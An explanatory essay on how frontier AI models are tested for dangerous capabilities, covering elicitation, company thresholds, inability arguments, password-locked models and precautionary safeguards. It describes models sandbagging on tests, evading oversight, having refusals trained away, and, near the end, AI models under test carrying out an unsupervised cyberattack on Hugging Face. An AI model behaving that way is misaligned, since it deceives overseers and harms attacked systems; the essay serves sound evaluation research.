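# Testing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities: persuasion, deception, the effect of scaffolding, and decisions under uncertainty

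## What dangerous capability evaluations measure and what a threshold is

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. For example, it may test whether a model can help a person with little training make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or manipulate people on a large scale. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these tests during development and before release. Outside organizations, such as the research non-profit METR, also run them. The aim is to find dangers before they lead to an accident or a crime.

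Companies use the results in their published safety policies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have such a policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that do. The core of each policy is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The policies began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers now build on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that companies signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply such a policy to the EU AI Office. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy.

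### One model, two results

Suppose a tester gives a model a small program and asks for an input that makes the program crash. The model can only read the code and write an answer. Its answer does not work, and the tester records a failure. The tester then lets the same model run the program, read the error messages and try again, and it finds an input that works. The model itself has not changed, so it is unclear which result shows its capability.

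Both measurements are sound, but the first is of the model by itself and the second is of the model with tools and a second attempt. Which one matters depends on the threat model, an account of who might cause harm with the model, how, and with what resources. Someone who wanted to attack real software would have a computer to run it on and could retry many times, so the second result is more relevant to that threat. It may still be too low, because the attacker may have better tools than the tester did.

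Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, using prompts, tools, software, further training or repeated attempts. Let S(m, e) be the score of model m under elicitation method e, and let E be the set of methods available to the person in the threat model. The capability that matters is the maximum of S(m, e) over all e in E. A tester tries only some of those methods, so apart from chance variation, the best score in the test is at most that maximum. The difference between the two is the elicitation gap. Testers can narrow the gap by trying harder, but they cannot calculate its size from their own results because they do not know the maximum.

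### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model's capability is what it can do, its propensity is how often it does it, and safeguards are the barriers a developer puts in the way. For example, a model might be able to write an excellent fraudulent letter, almost never write one unasked, and run behind a filter that blocks such letters. Each of these can change without the others changing.

Each also supports a different kind of safety argument. Stelling and colleagues list arguments from inability (the model lacks the dangerous capability), from control (safeguards prevent the harm even if the model has the capability) and from alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt the harm). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a claim of each kind. It says that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that safeguards would probably limit the most serious harm, and that the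 expected harm from the models' known misaligned behaviour is low.

The same division applies to influence over people. Efficacy is how well a model's attempts at influence work, and propensity is how often it makes them. Persuasion is changing people's beliefs or behaviour by any method. Manipulation is doing so by bypassing their reasoning, and deception is doing so by deliberately causing false beliefs.

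Refusals make these distinctions harder to draw. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, so a released model will usually refuse a question about growing a pathogen. A score of zero could mean that the model cannot answer or that it refuses to. Users can get round refusals with prompts called jailbreaks, and anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) can train the refusals away. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers therefore use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, even if the company has to make a separate variant. They run it at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. OpenAI assesses its safeguards separately.

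### Software, people and further training

A software scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory, planning steps or repeated attempts. In the crash example, the scaffold let the model run the program and make a second attempt. Human assistance is any hint, correction, choice or action that a person supplies while the model works. The tester would have given human assistance by remarking that long inputs looked promising. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, which changes the model's weights. Training the model beforehand on a thousand solved crashes would have been fine-tuning.

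Scaffolding, expert assistance and fine-tuning affect a threat in different ways, though people often group them together as "help". A scaffold is software, so once one person has written it, others can easily copy it. An expert's skill can't be copied this way, and a score that an expert helped to produce partly reflects that skill. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a service that adjusts them, which is why OpenAI lists it as an additional step when it plans to release the weights.

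The most confusing term is "autonomous". Autonomous capability is what a model can do without human assistance, with or without a software scaffold. Unscaffolded capability is what it can do without human assistance or a scaffold. Both terms suggest a model working alone, but company policies are mostly concerned with autonomy. OpenAI's most serious level for cyberattacks describes a "tool-augmented model" that works "without human intervention". In September 2026 the company placed its Astra model at that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, given the right tools and access, doesn't need a person to guide each step. A tester who removes the tools to see what a model can do "by itself" is measuring unscaffolded capability, and may miss the ability that the threshold describes.

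### From a test result to a decision

For biological weapons, OpenAI starts with a threat model in which someone with a basic technical background wants to create a known biological threat. It then sets the capability threshold, which a model reaches if it gives such a person meaningful help. Specialists write tests as proxies for this ability, covering stages from the first idea to release and including questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

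The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. No decision follows automatically from a score, because the group also weighs other factors, such as how sound the tests were.

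A capability threshold stands in for a risk threshold, which is the level of expected harm, in likelihood and severity, that the developer judges unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should state the risk they will tolerate and derive everything else from it. None of the twelve companies scored above 25% on doing so, largely because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated level of tolerable risk, an outsider can check whether a company followed any of the thresholds below but has little basis for judging whether those thresholds are strict enough.

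### The thresholds now in force

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new route to such harm that has no ready precedent. Models at High need adequate safeguards before deployment, and models at Critical also need them during development.

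| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle with tools and no human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | With tools and no human intervention, develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
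| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

These definitions date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI still used the Critical level to classify Astra in September. The table does not include persuasion. OpenAI's first framework did, and set the Critical level at content effective enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, an argument Zvi rejects.

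Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has five Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Two cover helping people carry out cyberattacks or attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another, which the company labels exploratory, covers manipulation strong enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. The remaining two cover AI research. A model reaches one when it has already sped up AI progress substantially, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost.

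Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are easy to confuse with the framework's older alert thresholds. An alert threshold is a result below a Critical level that warns that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. A Tracked level covers a less serious harm than a Critical level, "significant" instead of "severe", and calls for its own assessment and proportionate safeguards. There are two Tracked levels so far, one of which covers weapons of the kinds above. A model reaches the other when it is so aware of its situation and so skilled at evading basic oversight that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. A writer at GovAI, a research organisation on AI policy, objects in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, or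 which tests would determine whether a model could undermine human control.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
- A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need in order to develop new weapons of this kind.
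- An organisation relies heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage, raising the odds of a later catastrophe.
- AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research.

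Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' gains in one year. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, then a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen also counts. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, considers the two statements consistent because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

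The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

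The companies also use different baselines for uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. For novices and known biological threats, OpenAI compares with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic compares with the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore show more uplift under one policy than under another.

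### Why a success and a failure do not weigh the same

A model that finds a crash has shown that it can find that crash, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have had bad luck, poor tools or too few attempts. If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95 to the power of 10), while a user who makes a hundred attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts would reduce this error, but they would not make up for a tool that the tester did not supply or a scaffold that nobody has written yet. For that reason, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

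Google DeepMind worries less about the elicitation gap for AI research than for other capabilities. Outsiders may work harder than the company's testers to get a model to help with a cyberattack, for example, but the company does not expect anyone to work much harder than it does at speeding up AI research. Its own rate of progress is therefore useful evidence of how much its models can speed up that research.

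A model can also score low because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes sandbagging easier. Extra attempts and better tools do not remove this problem, because the model can underperform every time.

A success can also be misleading. The answer may have been in the model's training data, a person may have supplied the decisive step, or the test may be much easier than the real task. A genuine success proves that the model can do the tested task under the test conditions. Evaluators still need the threat model to judge whether that ability could lead to severe harm.

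Concluding from evidence that a model is below a capability threshold, or ruling out, therefore takes more than a low score. One remedy is a safety margin, a distance between the measured result and the threshold that allows for error and later improvement. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be, and asked instead for a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. OpenAI's committee may still conclude from low automated scores that a model is below the High threshold and recommend no further action, although the company regards such scores as lower bounds on capability. A false alarm means acting as if a model had crossed a threshold when it had not, and a missed alarm means failing to act when it had.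 Weighing the two errors against each other takes some decision mathematics.

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to handle the remaining doubt. Some think thorough enough testing can rule out a danger. Others think doubt that testing cannot resolve should itself trigger precautions. Still others think capability tests should not settle the matter either way, and that people should decide by judging a wider range of evidence.

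## The view that thorough testing can rule a danger out

A test that finds no dangerous capability proves little if an attacker could try harder than the tester did. People who think testing can rule a danger out accept this and conclude that testers should try harder than any attacker could. Suppose a team has the model's weights, a version that never refuses, specialists in the field, a large computing budget and several weeks, while the attackers it has in mind can only make repeated attempts through a chat window. The team trains the model on the dangerous task itself, and the model still falls far short. On this view, attackers with fewer advantages are unlikely to do better with the same model, so the danger is absent for now.

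Researchers call this an inability argument. It is one way to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes it as the kind of argument developers then mainly relied on. It is attractive because it does not depend on safeguards. A model that lacks an ability still lacks it when a filter fails, a user finds a jailbreak or a thief copies the weights.

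### The premises

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The testers have found the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The testers have built proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the dangerous work, and a model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous work either.
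3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the testers fine-tune it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has on those tasks. (This premise carries the most weight.)
5. The model will still be unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
6. The testers are good enough, compared with the users and the model, at finding ways to cause harm.

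It follows that the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting.

Premise 4 matters most because, without it, a failure after fine-tuning might mean only that the training was poor. Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet understand well when the premise holds. It may fail if the model can do the task in a way that the human demonstrations never show, or if the examples are too few or too similar. The training process may also go wrong for technical reasons, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist training.

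Proxy tasks are necessary because nobody can safely test whether a model can help build a real weapon. For cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) proposes capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find hidden text. The developer sets a passing score and must separately argue that the puzzles resemble real attacks closely enough. Such puzzles are usually easier than real attacks, which helps the argument because a model that cannot solve them probably lacks skills that a real attack would require.

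### Replacing the people one worries about

Clymer develops the comparison between testers and attackers in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. For each person or model that might cause the harm, the developer substitutes one that is at least as dangerous, which Clymer calls a bounding adversary. The developer measures how well the substitute does on a proxy task and uses the result to estimate the most harm the original could do. If the substitute cannot reach a dangerous level, the original should not be able to either.

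The substitute for human attackers is a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. Clymer imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try using the model. The substitute for the model is a version that behaves as badly as the real one might in use, in case the real one deliberately underperforms in tests.

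This turns a vague worry about unknown attackers into a comparison of their labour and skill with the red team's. It also limits the conclusion to attackers the red team outmatches. A hundred contractors may be a fair substitute for lone terrorists but a poor one for a government's hackers, so a developer could rule out the danger from the terrorists and still have to worry about the hackers.

Clymer raises the objection that no developer can assemble a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". After a model is released, thousands of people work on better prompts, tools and training methods, and some of their discoveries may make it far more dangerous than it was when the red team tested it.

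Clymer replies that developers can test repeatedly. The developer divides a long period of use into short ones, in which the available methods hardly change, and reruns the tests as methods improve. Lone attackers mostly rely on published methods, which the red team can also read, so the red team only has to outdo attackers who use the research community's latest published work, not the whole community. If a new round of tests shows a dangerous ability, the developer can restrict the model or withdraw it.

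The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers severe risks, commits signatories to updating the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is about to replace it. They also commit to updating a report when new developments seriously undermine the tests behind it. An attacker could still use a new method before the next round of tests, so the original result needs a safety margin that allows for better attack methods.

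Repeated testing offers much less protection once the weights are public. A new test may show that the model has become dangerous, but the developer cannot recall the copies. Before releasing the weights, the developer therefore has to forecast how much outsiders will improve the model over the whole time it is in use.

### Testing before safeguards are added

Even a red team with every other advantage could learn little from a model that refuses to answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test a version without safeguards as well as the version they release. Testing the released version shows how much harm the testers managed to get past the safeguards, but someone may later find a better jailbreak. Testing without safeguards lets companies estimate what an attacker could do after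 getting around them with a jailbreak, a fine-tuning service or stolen weights.

An inability argument depends on the test without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want models tested both with and without them, because testing a model that is harmless today can still show whether its safeguards would work on a more dangerous successor. They tried this on four models of the time, using questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the others with 10–15%.

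If 60% is the highest acceptable score, Claude and Gemini lack the dangerous ability and might be safe even with public weights, while o1 depends on its safeguards and GPT-4o needs better ones. If the limit is 80%, all four models pass. Bowen and colleagues offer these limits as illustrations, without claiming that either is right. Even a thorough test can't determine what score is acceptable, so ruling out a danger also requires a defensible threshold.

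Critics object that companies often test weaker versions of their models than they could. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, they found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place and that Meta had not made clear which version of Llama 3.1 it had tested for help with weapons. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. OpenAI had reported tests of o1 both with and without safeguards. Outside evaluators had mostly seen only versions with safeguards.

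A version that never refuses may still be weaker than one trained for a particular dangerous task. A former OpenAI employee writes in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained this way, and that there was little public evidence that it did so. In a comment on the post, a researcher who helped start this line of testing in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that the testing would be "worse than useless" if it never included fine-tuning.

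These complaints concern what companies do, and someone who believes testing can rule out a danger can agree with all of them. A company that has not fine-tuned its model for the task has not established premise 3, so it has not made the argument. The European Commission's chapter asks for more than many companies were doing in early 2025. Companies that sign the code agree to give testers suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and to match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the threat model. A company that builds a version without refusals has created something worth stealing, but Bowen and colleagues think strict security can manage that risk.

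### Recovering an ability known to be there

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tested elicitation methods on models whose abilities they already knew, because nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model. They trained language models to do well on certain tasks only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password.

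Some of the models had an ordinary password lock. Others had a tougher one based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing in chosen situations. One set of tasks was multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and in the other, the models had to write working programs.

The researchers tried to get past the locks by showing the model solved examples, writing the opening of its answer, adjusting its internal signals as it ran (activation steering) and fine-tuning it. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from models with either lock, and combining methods helped, but steering failed. The ability was much harder to recover on programming tasks, where only fine-tuning and a related method, training the model not to refuse, worked against the tougher lock.

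A tester who used only prompts would therefore have found the knowledge about weapons but missed the programming skill. Carrying out a cyberattack is more like writing programs than answering multiple-choice questions, so a model's failure under prompting alone is weak evidence that it can't carry one out. The success of fine-tuning, however, supports premise 4.

Clymer describes two limits to that support, which affect any experiment of this kind. First, the researchers installed the locks on purpose, and whatever holds back an ordinary model may respond differently to training. Clymer thinks success against several different kinds of lock would largely address this worry. Second, the researchers knew what to look for, because the password showed them the full ability. Such an experiment can't include an ability that nobody has yet managed to bring out, which is the kind a developer most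 needs to rule out.

### The safety margin

The argument requires a model to fail by a wide margin, because testers may miss some of its ability and outsiders may later improve it. METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous models provides a way to measure that margin. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person, and each level covers tasks about four times as long as those in the level below. Making a convincing phishing site is a level 3 task, while finding a flaw in a network, writing a worm to exploit it and taking over the machines is a level 6 task.

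The tester works out the average success rate at each level and adds these averages to get a total, L. The formula H = 4^L / 60 then converts the total into a time horizon in hours, which indicates roughly how long a task the model can handle. Take an invented model with these results:

| Level | Time a task takes a person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 80% |
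| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 40% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 10% |
| 4–6 | 4–256 hours | 0% |

Here L = 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.3, and 4^2.3 is about 24, so the measured horizon is 24 minutes. Suppose the danger begins at a horizon of 8 hours under the developer's threat model, and the developer expects better tools and further training to add one level. One level multiplies the horizon by four, which gives about 1.6 hours. This is still well below 8 hours, so the developer concludes that the model is safe in this respect.

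A more pessimistic developer might allow for two and a half levels of later improvement. That multiplies the horizon by 32 and gives almost 13 hours, which is over the threshold. The two developers have the same test result and the same threshold, but they reach opposite decisions because they allow for different amounts of improvement. The decision changes at an improvement of about twentyfold.

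METR had only rough estimates of how large the allowance should be and did not think it could yet defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one cautious rule for the models of early 2024. It thought a model with a measured horizon under an hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. The invented model would have passed under this rule.

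Scores also vary by chance, so METR recommends repeating the tasks until the tester is 95% confident that the score is below the threshold, with a correction for stopping as soon as the result looks good. It sees little point in demanding 99%, because there is usually more doubt about whether the threshold is in the right place. METR also warns that its tasks could miss some dangers entirely, such as a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but scores low because it is bad at using computers.

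Under the European Commission's chapter, signatories should include a safety margin whenever they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The chapter lists what the margin should allow for, including later improvements, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but gives no figure. Anthropic had already dropped the sixfold margin it had set for itself.

Another objection is that testers have too little time. METR designed its protocol to take about a month and cost less than $2 million. Outside evaluators sometimes have less than a week, or no access at all before release. The European Commission's chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

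The guidelines that METR (2024) published alongside the protocol address this by giving the model credit for improvements that testers have no time to make. Testers read the record of each failed attempt to find out why it failed. Some failures are spurious, meaning that a little training or a small change to the software would fix them. These include refusals, software bugs, and cases where the model submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left. Testers can fix these and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. They leave a failure in the score if it has no obvious remedy, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.

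At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result much and believe their margin is large enough. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat their score. METR regards a month of unsuccessful effort as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a great deal of work, but it notes that the team may have missed a simple trick and that general progress may later make the work easy. METR had not carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines, and it described its advice as informed guesswork.

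### A worst-case test of an open model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Because OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once they were public, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before the release. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

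The researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for success. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist questions from public and private collections. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real procedures for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave it a terminal, hacking tools and a browser that blocked pages with the solutions.

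They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its High threshold in both areas. In biology they also compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3 Thinking).

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four OpenAI tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the most capable, often by little |
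| Biology, four tests from the non-profit SecureBio | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek's model with browsing |
| Hacking puzzles for professionals | Worse | No comparison |
| Simulated computer networks | Both scored 0% without hints | No comparison |

In biology, much of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. A company that tested just the version with safeguards would have seen only the score of zero.

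In cybersecurity, the researchers fine-tuned the model on successful solutions and had it choose among several possible next steps, but no extra method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

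Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not significantly advance them, and the finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They acknowledge that they may have missed some of its ability. Their training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, although other research had shown that more elaborate ones help. An attacker could also pretrain the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models they compared it with, so they probably underestimated those models.

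The study comes close to using a bounding adversary in training, since few attackers could match OpenAI's methods and budget, but an ordinary attacker might well have done better on scaffolding. Many of the model's cybersecurity failures came from giving up too early, mishandling tools and managing time badly. Some of these resemble failures that METR classes as spurious in its guidelines and would fix or count as successes.

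The evidence that the release added little to existing dangers is stronger than the evidence that gpt-oss was safely below the High threshold. The second claim depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High, and gpt-oss did at least as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. By then OpenAI was treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so gpt-oss may not have been far below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could take open models to a High or Critical level without any single release looking alarming.

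### When a model reaches the threshold

Clymer and colleagues think the inability argument is enough on its own while models are far from dangerous, but expect it to fail as they improve. A model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the abilities the tests look for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same prediction. It has already come true for cyberattacks at OpenAI, where Astra is at the Critical level.

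A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards will hold, and it can use much of the same method. The red team now attacks the model together with its filters and monitors, and the developer has to defend nearly the same premises about proxy tasks, elicitation and the testers' skill. The testers have some advantages, because they know how the safeguards work and can try one attack after another. But Clymer and colleagues doubt that this will be enough against a model whose work people can no longer reliably check, since such a model might get around the safeguards in a way no human tester had considered.

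## The view that unresolved doubt should trigger precautions

People who hope to rule out a danger respond to a low score by testing harder. Others think a developer often has to decide before it can finish that testing. They believe the developer should turn on stronger safeguards once it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, without waiting for proof.

### Where the burden of proof lies

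The argument starts from a premise in OpenAI's own policy, that any single elicitation effort gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose a test gives a result L, the threshold is T, and the developer allows an amount G for ability the test missed and later improvement. If L is at least T, the model has crossed the threshold. If L + G is below T, the developer can rule that out. If L is below T but L + G is not, the developer can't tell from the evidence. A developer that waits for proof treats such a model as safe, while one that takes the precautionary view treats it as dangerous until further evidence shows otherwise.

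The size of the safety margin can decide whether a developer takes precautions. For the invented model with a 24-minute time horizon, the more pessimistic developer multiplied the result by 32 and could not rule out the danger. On the precautionary view, that developer would switch on safeguards even though the measured horizon was a twentieth of the dangerous one. Anyone who takes this view therefore has to justify the safety margin, just as much as someone making the inability argument does.

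One reason to take precautions before a model is proven dangerous is that both the proof and the safeguards take time. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic notes that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, which is when the result matters most. Safeguards also take time to build and debug, so a company that started work only once it had proof would have none ready. Another reason is that a company can remove a needless safeguard, but nobody can undo an epidemic. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI rejects the idea that it could "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough. How probable a danger must be to justify precautions depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and how much from failing to act.

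Some doubt would also remain after any amount of elicitation. OpenAI acknowledges that its biology assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. A red team might elicit everything a model knows about virology and still not learn whether that knowledge would enable a novice to complete the hardest step.

The companies' policies set different triggers. Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. OpenAI's framework commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. That condition is harder to meet than Anthropic's, but in practice OpenAI has taken precautions when it simply could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold.

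A tester can apply the same principle to a single score. OpenAI gave its Astra model 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical, unwritten knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with 80% as the score that would suggest danger. Astra refused 16 of them. It scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as correct, so the treatment of refusals determined whether it reached 80%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which it calls a conservative upper bound. That figure allows for answers the model withheld, but not for answers it might have found with better tools.

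### Biology in 2025

Anthropic took precautions when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it was unsure whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, including tasks on acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. These results did not settle the question, and Anthropic was also unsure about parts of its threat model, such as how long an attacker would need access to the model and how many potential attackers there were.

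Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for AI Safety Level 3, the stronger of the two sets of protections it then used, and activated them. Separate models called classifiers began checking users' messages and Opus 4's answers and blocking a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. The company paid outsiders to report jailbreaks that worked across many questions, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, which Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes as a mix of prevention and detection. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief copying something as large as a model would need a long time and might be noticed.

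Anthropic had started preparing these measures after launching Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed under the older protections because it had also improved, but not enough to come near the threshold.

OpenAI moved in the same direction a month later. On 18 June 2025 it announced that it expected its coming models to reach its High level in biology, and that it had already put early versions of the safeguards into models below that level, such as o3. On 17 July it released ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe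 biological harm, but would treat it as High as a precaution. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging unsafe requests for expert review. The article also quotes an OpenAI researcher who believed that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

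OpenAI applied the new label without a jump in test results. In *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch, a critic who tracks companies' safety claims, found that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. ChatGPT Agent had more tools than o3, which may justify some of the difference in classification. OpenAI may also have become less willing to give a model the benefit of the doubt. If so, o3 was an unreliable baseline for Wallace and colleagues, who judged the open model gpt-oss partly by comparing it with o3.

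*Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. But neither company quickly learned whether its alarm about biological risks had been right. The following year, OpenAI raised an alarm about cyberattacks and reached a firm conclusion within weeks.

### Astra, from alarm to release

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no person directing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most advanced released model, and an unreleased one. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was still tightening its security in response to the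 attack when the doubts about Astra arose.

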